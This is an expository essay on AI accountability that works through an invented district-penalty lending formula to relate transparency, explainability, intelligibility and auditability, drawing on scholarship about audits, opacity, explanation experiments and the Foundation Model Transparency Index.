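# Intelligibility and AI accountability: how transparency and explainability relate to auditability

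## Accountability, audits and opaque systems

Accountability in artificial intelligence concerns who must answer for what an AI system does, to whom, and what can happen to them if the answer is poor. Legislators, campaigners and researchers who want accountable AI commonly ask for systems that are transparent, explainable, intelligible and auditable. A system is transparent if information is available about it, how it was made and how it is used. It is explainable if reasons or evidence can be given for how it produced an output. It is intelligible to a particular person if that person understands it well enough for a particular purpose. It is auditable if the properties of the system and its records let an independent party check it systematically.

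Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that people often conflate transparency, explainability and auditability. They hold that a system can be auditable whether or not it is transparent or explainable. But they also count both properties among the critical contributors to auditability, so the relation between the three is unsettled even within one chapter.

### An invented lender

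Consider a lender that decides on personal loans with a score. An applicant gains 4 points for every £10,000 of annual income, loses 10 for each missed payment on record, and loses 8 for living in district B:

score = 4 × (income ÷ £10,000) − 10 × (missed payments) − 8 (if in district B)

The lender approves anyone who scores 10 or more. One applicant earns £40,000 a year, has never missed a payment and lives in district B. The applicant gets 16 points for income but loses 8 for the address, so the lender refuses the loan with a score of 8. Outside the district, the same person would have scored 16 and been approved. Someone with a clean payment record needs an income of £45,000 in district B but only £25,000 elsewhere, so the district penalty is equivalent to £20,000 of annual income.

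The applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan and what would change the decision. The lender's engineer wants to know whether the program computes the rule correctly and whether the score still separates people who repay from people who default. A regulator cares less about the single refusal than about the pattern, and asks whether the £20,000 gap falls mainly on one ethnic group and whether the lender can justify it. Members of the public, most of whom will never apply, may ask whether lenders should judge people by their address at all.

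An explanation that satisfies one person can be useless to another. "You needed £5,000 more income" is a good reply to a rejected loan applicant, but a regulator could collect a thousand such replies and still not know why the lender penalises a particular district. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), a guide to explanation techniques by IBM researchers, uses a similar loan case. A loan officer checking a recommendation to approve Alice gains confidence from seeing that the bank approved similar people, while Bob, whom the bank refused, wants to know what he could do to get a different decision next time. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) generalises the point with a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, matching different groups of people to different questions about a program: what it does, why it does it, how it does it, and where in the machine this happens.

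### Accountability as a relation

Even a lender that answered all four questions would not yet be accountable as scholars of government use the word. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question and judge that account, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, when the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether an official or agency was accountable.

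In the example, the lender is the actor. The scoring rule cannot be one, since it has no conduct to justify and nothing to lose. The forum might be a court, a financial regulator or an ombudsman. The lender informs the forum about its refusals, and the forum questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, then passes judgment. Suppose instead that the lender publishes its whole formula on its website, but nobody has the standing to demand a justification for the 8 points. The lender is then transparent, but Bovens treats transparency as only a prerequisite of accountability, because publishing information does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by a specific forum.

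Scholars disagree about the last element, consequences. Some would call a relation accountable if the actor reports, justifies and debates, even with no prospect of a penalty. Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because this separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences need not be formal. Ombudsmen in many countries secure redress even though they cannot impose sanctions, and bad publicity can end a career. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the relation to AI and states the requirement more bluntly: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." In the *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, accountability only "may require enforceable consequences". The stricter view seems right for the lender. A firm that can receive an adverse judgement and carry on without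 any loss, even of reputation, has little reason to stop subtracting the 8 points.

Kun adds a further step, updating the AI system, because the purpose of accountability is to improve later conduct. Compensation would help the applicant whom the lender has already refused, and removing the district penalty would help everyone who applies afterwards. Kun's chapter is somewhat inconsistent about who is supposed to answer. It opens with the complaint that people cannot question or sanction today's AI, as if the software were at fault, but in its working definition a forum puts questions about the AI to "a responsible party". The working definition is more usable because someone has to be able to bear the consequences.

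It may be hard to identify the person responsible. Perhaps a data broker supplied the payment records, a consultant chose the point values and a manager set the pass mark at 10. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and notes that legal and administrative forums often avoid it by treating the organisation as the actor, so they don't have to work out which official did what. An organisation also faces the problem of many eyes, because courts, auditors, professional bodies and the press want different information and judge by different criteria. The lender could satisfy a court that its penalty was lawful and still be criticised in the press.

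### Audits

A forum needs facts before it can judge, and it can get them from an audit, which is a systematic check of a system, or of the organisation running it, against a stated standard or claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable AI systems, separates two activities that an audit can combine. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation, and in an audit the auditor does this against a standard. If the lender announces that address never affects its decisions, an auditor can refute the claim with two applications that differ only in address but receive different decisions. To judge whether the district penalty is acceptable, the auditor also needs a standard, such as a discrimination statute.

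The two-application test has a long history. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa connects AI audits with the work of social scientists who, from the 1960s, tested whether American employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. In these studies, as Kun describes them, two testers who are closely alike except in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord. The researchers repeat this with many pairs and look for a difference in treatment. To test the lender, an auditor would submit two applications with an income of £40,000 and no missed payments, only one of them from district B. If the lender approves one and refuses the other, the auditor learns, without seeing the formula, that address can decide a case.

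In the other model, financial auditing, the company has to hand over its data. Metaxa says in the Penn Engineering interview that AI audits are typically done from the outside, without the company's cooperation, but Brundage and colleagues include "deep, secure access to non-public information" in their definition. "Audit" can therefore mean either an outsider's experiment or an inspection of confidential files. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that there is no settled understanding of what an algorithmic audit is, and that a law calling for one could mean anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous independent review.

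Some of the confusion is about who does the audit. An internal audit serves the organisation's own leadership. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a function that reports directly to the board, which gives the auditors some distance from the managers whose work they examine. The organisation's own staff usually do the work, though the paper lists outsourcing the whole function as an option. Independent third parties carry out external audits: specialist firms, researchers, civil society groups, or government-designated bodies.

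Verma and colleagues report that outsiders tend to distrust internal audits, partly because companies rarely share the results. Companies may also go easy on themselves, which NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* gives as a reason for using outside evaluators. But NTIA also concedes that pressure to disclose results can make internal audits less rigorous. An engineer who suspects that district B is standing in for ethnicity will probably say so more frankly in a memo that outsiders won't see.

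The NTIA glossary reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations. Much of what researchers publish as auditing would not meet that definition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI systems as integrated wholes, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and that more than 66% were concepts or proposals.

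The timing of an audit also affects what it can find. Before deployment, an auditor can only test a system on the uses that its makers expect. This may be the only acceptable time to look for rare or very dangerous failures, but Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that external auditors can take part only if the company invites them or the law requires it. After deployment, auditors can examine a record of what the system actually did, either once, at intervals or continuously, but harm may already have happened. A check before launch also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or users change their habits. Even a check of the lender's fixed formula can go out of date, because if the council redraws the boundary of district B, the same formula will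 penalise different people.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) sets out several targets for audits of systems in use. A functional audit of the lender would check whether the score still predicts repayment, and an operational audit would check whether the software logs every decision. Auditors could also study how people interact with the system, for instance whether loan officers ever overrule the score, or check compliance with lending law. They could look at large-scale impact, such as whether credit is becoming scarce across district B, which they could not see from any single application file.

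An audit does not make anyone accountable by itself. Diakopoulos argues that audits produce information which forums must then work to understand, use and apply. NTIA similarly calls evaluations "accountability inputs" and the consequences that regulators, courts and markets impose "accountability outputs". In the case of SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines built for travel agents, rival airlines did the audit, but only a regulator could change the rules. The rivals noticed that their flights kept going missing from SABRE's search results, and they compiled data on the pattern. In 1983 the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation. According to Metaxa, in the Penn Engineering interview, the president of American Airlines replied in effect that of course the system was biased in the company's favour, since that was why the company had developed it. The Board eventually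 banned "display bias" in SABRE and similar systems.

Audits can also begin before anyone has decided what will follow from their findings. In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027. If an auditor finds a serious problem, any consequences will have to come from that board, or from customers, courts or regulators using powers that the pledges do not give them.

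Audit findings also have to withstand the audited company's objections. Diakopoulos notes that the less a company can fault an auditor's methods, the less room it has to dispute what the findings mean for its own accountability. For example, a company could blame the result from one pair of test applications on a mistyped income, but it could not plausibly explain away five hundred pairs that way.

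### Three sources of opacity

Readers of this example can see the lender's rule, but an applicant usually cannot, and with many AI systems even the people who built them cannot follow the rule. A few terms help explain why. A model is the component of an AI system that turns inputs into outputs, here the scoring formula. Its input features are the facts it takes in, here income, missed payments and district. Its parameters are the numbers that determine how much each feature counts, here 4, −10 and −8. Querying the model means submitting one set of inputs and reading the output. A person chose the lender's parameters, but in machine learning a training program adjusts them step by step until the outputs fit a body of past examples, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid.

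In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why such a system may be opaque. The simplest is secrecy. A lender may hide its formula to keep it from competitors, to stop applicants from gaming it, or to avoid discussing district B. Anyone who can do basic arithmetic could follow the formula if the lender disclosed it.

Lack of technical literacy is another barrier. Even if the lender published everything as several hundred lines of program code, most applicants could not understand it, though a friend who can program could help them.

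The remaining source of opacity is the scale of learned models and the way they work. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a model that takes in 2,000 features and has five million parameters, all set by training. The engineer can print out every parameter, but no single one corresponds to "minus 8 for district B". An address now affects the score through thousands of parameters, and its effect depends on the values of the other features. Burrell described a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and human reasoning, and illustrated it with a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The network's internal units do not correspond to the strokes and loops that a person would look for.

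Disclosure deals with secrecy, and an expert can read code on behalf of someone who cannot. Neither is enough for the large learned model, because the lender's own engineer has both full access and the expertise, and still cannot say what the model does with an address. An auditor can still use paired applications, which don't require reading the rule, but can learn less from each pair. The old formula took the same 8 points off every applicant living in district B. In the learned model, living there might make no difference at an income of £40,000 and lower the score a great deal at £60,000, so an auditor would have to send pairs across the whole range of incomes and payment histories before saying how the lender treats the district.

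## What intelligibility means

The lender's engineer has access to the learned model but does not understand it, so the model is not intelligible to the engineer. Whether a system is intelligible depends on which aspect of it is in question, who is trying to understand it, and for what purpose. Saying only that a model "is intelligible" leaves out the person and the purpose, and changing either can change whether the statement is true.

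The applicant who scored 8 under the lender's original formula wants to know what would have got the loan approved. The applicant does the sum and sees that £5,000 more income would have been enough, so the formula is intelligible to them for that purpose. If the aspect examined is the program code instead, an applicant who cannot program learns nothing from it. Intelligibility also depends on the person, since the same code is intelligible to an engineer who can read it. Finally, it depends on the purpose. If the applicant wants to decide whether the district penalty is unfair enough to complain about, the formula isn't intelligible, because it gives the size of the penalty but no reason for it.

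A more detailed explanation is not always more useful. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, describe a semi-autonomous car that does not slow for a passing cyclist. To step in, the driver needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist. A crash investigator needs a detailed record of everything that went into the car's decision. That record would overwhelm the driver, and engineers could not find the fault from the driver's warning alone. Measures of understanding therefore have to account for the field of use, the function of the explanation and what the audience already knows, as *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out.

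### The term in policy

Witnesses to the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence spoke of transparency, interpretability and explainability, sometimes interchangeably. In its report *AI in the UK*, published in April 2018, the committee used "intelligibility" for "the broader issue", for simplicity. It identified "two broad approaches to intelligibility", technical transparency and explainability. Technical transparency aims to ensure "that experts can understand how an AI system has been put together", for example by reading its source code. Explainability means developing systems so that "they can explain the information and logic used to arrive at their decisions".

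The committee recognised that source code will not necessarily reveal why a system made a decision, partly because the code does not include the input data. Suppose a data broker has attached somebody else's missed payment to the file of an applicant who earns £40,000 and lives outside district B. The applicant's score drops from 16 to 6, but the lender's code does not show the error. The committee expected explainability to be more useful than transparency to citizens and consumers in most cases. For certain safety-critical uses, it wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent kinds of AI, even if they were somewhat less accurate.

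Its main recommendation, which was stricter and less precise, was that no one should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. For the lender's learned model, a full explanation would cover five million parameters and be useless to an applicant, while one that satisfied the applicant would leave nearly all of them out. The committee had just observed that the owner of a self-driving car and an accident investigator need different explanations, so by "satisfactory" it presumably meant satisfactory to whoever is asking. In its 2020 draft, NIST, the US standards institute, similarly asked for explanations that are "meaningful" to their recipients.

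Terminology still varied after the Lords chose their word, even in Britain. *Interpretable machine learning*, a briefing from October 2020, uses "interpretability" for the ability to present or explain a system's decision-making in terms people can understand.

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared 47 principles for AI from six documents, including the Lords'. Most fitted under four headings from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. But all six documents also referred to a need to understand AI decision-making and hold it to account, which none of the four headings covered. Floridi and Cowls added a fifth principle, "explicability", which combines intelligibility in "the epistemological sense", as an answer to the question "how does it work?", with accountability in "the ethical sense", as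 an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?"

Floridi and Cowls want AI to be intelligible both to experts, such as engineers, and to non-experts, such as patients. This identifies who should understand a system but not what they need to understand it for. "How does it work?" is a natural question for an engineer, whereas a refused applicant may only want to know what to do differently. Floridi and Cowls combine intelligibility and accountability in one principle because they think people must adequately understand why a bad outcome arose to know whom to hold accountable for it. Combining them can still obscure the absence of one. For example, the lender could name a director who answers for the learned model although nobody can say how it works.

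### Models that are hard to follow and models that are hard to justify

People who say they can't understand a model may mean that they can't follow its rules, or that they can follow the rules but don't see why they make sense. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call the first problem inscrutability and the second nonintuitiveness, and argue that they need different remedies.

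A model is inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Selbst and Barocas relate this to four mathematical properties, and the lender's old formula shows how each one helps a reader understand the effect of income on the score. The formula is linear, so an extra £10,000 adds 4 points whatever the applicant already earns. It is monotonic, so more income never lowers the score. It is continuous, so a small rise in income never causes a jump in the score. It has only three dimensions (income, missed payments and district).

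A real credit scorecard from around 1980, which Selbst and Barocas take from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, lacked most of these properties. Applicants got 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 for six months to one year five months, and 27 for a year and a half to three years five months. They did not reach 39 again until seven and a half years. A reader can still look up any one row. In the lender's learned model, however, the effect of any of the 2,000 features may depend on any other, so a reader would have to consider 1,999,000 pairs, as well as combinations of three or more.

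A nonintuitive model may be very simple. Selbst and Barocas discuss a study which found that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Suppose an employer gave applicants 5 extra points for having installed their own browser. Everyone could understand how the rule works, but it would be hard to say why a browser should matter. An executive at the company involved suggested that installing one shows that a person makes active choices. That may be true, or the browser may be a proxy for something else, or the pattern may be a coincidence. The rule is intelligible enough for a recruiter to predict an applicant's points, but not to judge whether using them is fair.

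A clearer description of the rules can help with an inscrutable model, but not with the browser rule, which is already as clear as it could be. Selbst and Barocas argue that justifying such a rule requires information about the developers' goals, the alternatives they considered and the constraints they worked under. Selbst and Barocas distrust the stories that people supply instead. While writing, they both remembered a well-known image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, but they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, so the story was evidently just as convincing either way.

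### Understanding as an ability

People are poor judges of whether they understand something, so it is safer to look at what they can do. Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs, say what would happen if the inputs were different, or notice when it has gone wrong. A person can have one of these abilities without the others.

The ability to predict outputs underlies what Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls simulatability: whether a person can use a model's inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The old lending formula passes this test easily, but Lipton argues that no type of model passes automatically. A formula of the same kind with thousands of terms could be harder to work through than a small neural network, although people usually consider such formulas readable and neural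 networks opaque.

He also notes that a model can be large even when computing one output takes little effort. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A full tree with 20 questions on every path has 2²⁰ endpoints, or just over a million. An applicant could follow their own path in a few minutes, so the tree is simulatable for one case, but no one could read the whole tree as a general policy. Researchers still use the concept. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limited the depth of ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable.

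*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes what-if questions as a better criterion, under which a model is intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how changing a feature will change the output, and can reliably adjust the model's response. Anyone who can simulate a model can predict the effect of a change, but the reverse does not hold. If the lender extended its simple points system to 2,000 features, nobody could add up a score in their head, but anyone could look up the entry for district B and see that moving out would add 8 points. To know whether 8 points would be enough, the applicant would also need their current total, which the lender could print on the refusal letter.

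What-if questions can also test understanding. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) counts an explanation as good only if its audience can confidently pick the right answer to such a question. The lender could ask refused applicants whether a neighbour with the same income and one missed payment would get the loan. The test matters because people tend to apply an explanation of one case to others, and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* warns that this can make them overconfident. An applicant who has heard "you needed £5,000 more income" may well conclude that everyone needs £45,000. But people outside district B need much less, and those inside it with a single missed payment need £70,000.

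The philosopher Andrés Páez sets a stricter standard in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020). He argues that altering the data and reading off the new result is not genuine counterfactual reasoning, because such reasoning depends on knowing how the model works. Similarly, he says, a person who knows nothing about the structure and chemistry of the atmosphere cannot work out what would happen to temperatures if human activity stopped. An applicant with an online loan calculator would be in a similar position, able to get answers but not to reason their way to them. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a loan, but it matters a good deal to anyone who has to draw conclusions about cases they have not tried.

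People need to know about the world as well as the model to notice an error. Researchers who inspected a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. As Lipton explains, the pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had protected them. Doctors could spot the problem because they know what asthma does to the lungs. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had linked lower risk to skin cancer instead. Experts could have read that rule just as easily, but they would not have known whether to remove it.

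### Understanding from a false account

Nobody can simulate the learned lending model, so any account of it that a person can grasp will leave things out and may be strictly false. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a survey of open problems in the field, describes a spectrum of philosophical views on whether such an account can still give understanding. Philosophers at one end accept that distorted or even false accounts can. The opposing intuition is that a false account gives only the feeling of understanding. Sciences rely on deliberate falsehoods, such as the frictionless surfaces of school physics, but students learn that friction exists and roughly when it matters.

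Suppose half of the applicants from district B earn £40,000 and the other half £60,000, and the learned model takes nothing off the lower earners' scores for their address but takes 16 points off the higher earners'. An analyst reports that "living in district B lowers an applicant's score by about 8 points". That is the correct average, but no applicant loses 8 points. The summary gives a regulator comparing districts a fair idea of the size of the gap, but it could lead an applicant earning £40,000 to move house when doing so would not raise their score.

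Both sides of the dispute can accept that a simplification supports some what-if answers and not others, and that a person who does not know which ones it supports is worse off than someone who knows that they are ignorant. The analyst's sentence would be much safer if a second sentence said that the penalty depends heavily on income. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* adds that understanding a single prediction and understanding a simplified approximation of the whole model may involve different mental processes. If so, success with one would be weak evidence of success with the other, and only experiments on real users could show how weak that evidence is.

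### What applicants and auditors need

An applicant needs only a small part of this. They need to be able to answer what-if questions about their own case, especially about things they could change, and to notice if the lender has used a wrong fact about them, such as a missed payment that was not theirs. They don't need to simulate the model or know how it treats someone earning £90,000. If they want to contest the rule as well as the result, they also need to know the reason for the rule.

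An auditor checking for discrimination has to answer what-if questions about the whole range of applicants, including combinations of characteristics that nobody has yet submitted. Simplified accounts of the model are therefore riskier for an auditor, who has to know where they are inaccurate. An auditor hardly needs to simulate the model mentally, because a computer can run it a million times, but does need to know enough about lending to recognise a suspicious pattern in the results. If the pattern is a penalty on district B, running the model again will not show why the lender allowed it, so the auditor has to question the lender's staff or read its files.

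## What transparency means, and why disclosure may not inform

Whether an auditor can read the lender's files depends on the lender's transparency, meaning how much information it makes available. A claim that a system is transparent is incomplete unless it includes what information is available, to whom, and when. The lender might publish its formula, show its old loan records only to a regulator, and tell applicants about the district penalty only after refusing them. An applicant who knew about the penalty beforehand could have gone to another lender first.

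People who call for transparency often leave these details out. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) lists seven definitions in use. In work on reproducibility, transparency means disclosing what others need to reproduce a system's performance, while in work on fairness it means disclosing how the system represents and treats different groups. The lender could do either without the other. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, adds that the word can refer to a property of the system or to what the people facing it can know. Code that the lender posts online is transparent in the first sense, but not in the second for an applicant who cannot program. "Intelligible" is the clearer word for the second sense.

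### The rule, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) divides transparency into three kinds, according to what someone knows about a program. She sets aside secrecy and lack of training, and concentrates on systems that remain opaque to experts with full access. Transparency in her sense therefore requires that an expert be able to know something about the system, so making information available is not enough. Her division is also a good guide to what an auditor should ask for.

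Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. For the lender's old formula, these rules are the points given for income, missed payments and district, and the pass mark of 10. An auditor needs this kind of transparency to judge whether the rule itself is lawful.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Suppose the lender's program drops the remainder when it divides income by £10,000. An applicant in district B with a clean record and an income of £45,000 should score exactly 10 and get the loan. The program counts four lots of £10,000 instead of four and a half, so it scores the applicant 8 and refuses the loan. No one could find this mistake by reading the formula. Creel describes a real case from cosmology, in which scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with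 two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not known about. An auditor checking that a program computes the approved rule therefore needs either the code or a second program that computes the same rule.

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion when a program ran, including the hardware and the input data. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a balloon-borne telescope even if the algorithm and code are correct. In lending, the error would usually be a wrong entry in an applicant's file, so an auditor investigating a single refusal needs a record of what went into that decision.

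Creel also discusses the risk scores that American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. These scores often count a defendant's previous arrests, so if police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crime, the scores reflect that bias. The record of a defendant's score would show how many arrests went into it, but the auditor would also have to find out how the arrest data came about.

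Any of the three kinds can exist without the others. An engineer who has the parameters of a small neural network can trace how every unit responds to an image and predict the final classification, but still not know what rule the network has learned or how much each unit contributed. Software that people wrote by hand can also become opaque in this way. Climate modellers add "kludges", local fixes that make the model work but have no theoretical basis, so the documented algorithm may no longer exactly match the one the program follows.

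Some audit questions can be answered without any of the three. An auditor can test whether address affects decisions by submitting paired applications that differ only in address, and the lender's reason for choosing 8 points is more likely to be in meeting minutes.

### Disclosure without understanding, and the reverse

The AI companies DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download the weights (the parameters set by training) of their main models, but no one can tell from reading the weights how a model will treat a loan application. The weights are still useful to an auditor, who can run the model as often as necessary without the developer watching or changing it during the audit.

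The weights also reveal little about how the developer made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code. An auditor could use the data to check what the Swiss model learned from, though its weights are no easier to interpret than any other model's.

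Now suppose the lender publishes nothing and sends the refused applicant a two-line letter: "Your score was 8 and the pass mark is 10. With £5,000 more income you would have been approved." The applicant understands the whole letter, although the formula, the code and the data remain secret. Understanding a system requires some disclosure, and the letter is itself a small one, but the amount a company discloses is a poor guide to how much anyone understands.

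The secrecy would matter if the letter were false. Mei and colleagues want users to receive information that is understandable, relevant to their own dealings with the system, and honest. The applicant can judge whether the letter is clear and relevant, but only someone with access to the model or its records can tell whether another £5,000 would have been enough.

### An experiment with visible models

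People may not use a model better just because they can see it and follow its arithmetic. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple points-style formula.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some got a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others got one that used eight. Within each group, half could see how many dollars the model added or subtracted for each feature, and the other half saw only its predictions. Another group had no model. Everyone judged the same apartments, and the two models' rounded predictions were identical with one exception, so the groups differed almost entirely in how the researchers presented the model. After ten practice apartments,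 participants judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, the people who could see the two-feature model's workings would have done better by copying its predictions.

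The researchers designed the last apartment so that the model would overestimate its price. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the model's workings stayed closer to that prediction than those who could not (p = 0.003, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand if visibility had no effect). For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, visibility made no significant difference to how far participants departed from the prediction.

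The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and all the prices divided by ten, to rule out unfamiliarity with New York prices as the cause, and got much the same results. In a third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they were introduced to the model, and this time those who saw its workings were no worse at correcting it. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested whether a warning would help. Without one, seeing the model's workings again made people less likely to correct it. When a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference largely disappeared.

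Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information distracted people from the apartment itself. If so, even a little information can distract, since the visible model in the fourth experiment had only two features. The evidence dates from 2018, comes from one team, and concerns members of the public who were paid a small flat fee to use a price formula. Experienced loan officers might be more careful, and the results may not apply to language models, whose weights no user could follow. But the results refute the assumption that showing people a readable model will reliably help them catch its mistakes.

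The researchers themselves benefited from a readable model. They designed the trap by noticing that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a hidden model. Like auditors, they were looking for inputs on which the model would fail, whereas the participants had to settle on a price for one apartment. A lender could reasonably give its auditor the whole formula and warn its loan officers whenever an application looks odd.

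### Seeing, knowing and governing

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) sets out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal for holding systems accountable. It criticizes the assumption that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it. The apartment experiments show one gap between seeing and knowing, and a company can widen that gap on purpose. For example, the lender could answer a question about district B with a 2,000-page description of every feature in its learned model, where the answer would be very hard to find.

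Defenders of disclosure can reply that not everyone has to read the 2,000 pages. If one journalist or campaigner does, everyone else can learn from the resulting article. This is a good reply for a large bank that attracts scrutiny, but a much weaker one for a small lender whose documents nobody has a reason to open.

The gap between knowing and governing is harder to close with information. Everyone in district B may understand the 8-point penalty and still have no other lender nearby and nobody to complain to. A family may also learn why it was refused only after losing the house it wanted to buy, when it can no longer do anything about the refusal. Ananny and Crawford conclude that transparency is inadequate for understanding and governing algorithmic systems, and sketch a different typology of accountability.

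### What AI developers disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on, for transparency. A company can earn up to 100 points, one for each item it adequately discloses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

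The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the decline. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and left only nine unchanged. They also made several indicators stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies did stop publishing some information. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but did not in 2025.

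Developers disclose least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and the languages in it. On average they earned 15% of the available points for this, compared with 25% for data on how people use the models and 26% for computing power. They disclosed most about measures to reduce risks in products built on their models (75%) and about their acceptable use policies (69%). These documents would be much more useful to a customer or a lawyer than to someone trying to work out why a model behaves as it does.

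Published test results can be hard to check too. Twelve of the 13 companies reported how capable their models were, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or training on those questions. Only four companies evaluated risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

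A company can release its models' weights and still score poorly. The five companies that released weights scored higher on average than the other eight, but DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Writer, which sells its models to businesses and does not release their weights, scored 72.

Much of what developers disclose appears in model cards, documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits. Datasheets similarly describe how a dataset was produced and what it is suitable for. Some model cards have grown very long, although Mei and colleagues describe the model card as a simple set of data points. According to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that condenses these documents into trading cards, the model card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is 28,000 words long. It takes about two hours to read.

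A long disclosure can still omit basic facts. Six companies in the 2025 index, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Wan and colleagues conclude that current model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential information.

### The costs of disclosure

Companies have some good reasons for withholding information, such as preventing people from gaming the system. If the lender publishes the district penalty, applicants in district B may give a relative's address. The penalty for missed payments would be harder to game, because the obvious way to avoid it is to pay on time, which is what the lender wants. The risk of gaming is greatest for features that people can change without becoming more likely to repay, and a lender worried about those should also ask why it relies on them.

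Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing the data. The lender's records of past loans contain financial details of thousands of people who never agreed to make them public. But the lender could still disclose how many past borrowers came from each district and how many of them repaid.

Commercial secrecy is harder to assess from outside. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers may hide details of their computing power because they regard it as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion in 2025. However, disclosure that exposes a developer to legal risk may help an author who wants to know whether the company used their book.

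Wan and colleagues also note that IBM earned all 34 points for information about how it built its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and infer that companies have considerable choice in how much they disclose. IBM sells to businesses, which want assurances about training data before they build on a model, so openness may help its sales. IBM's example shows that a developer can disclose this much and stay in business, but a company that depends on chatbot subscriptions might gain less from doing the same.

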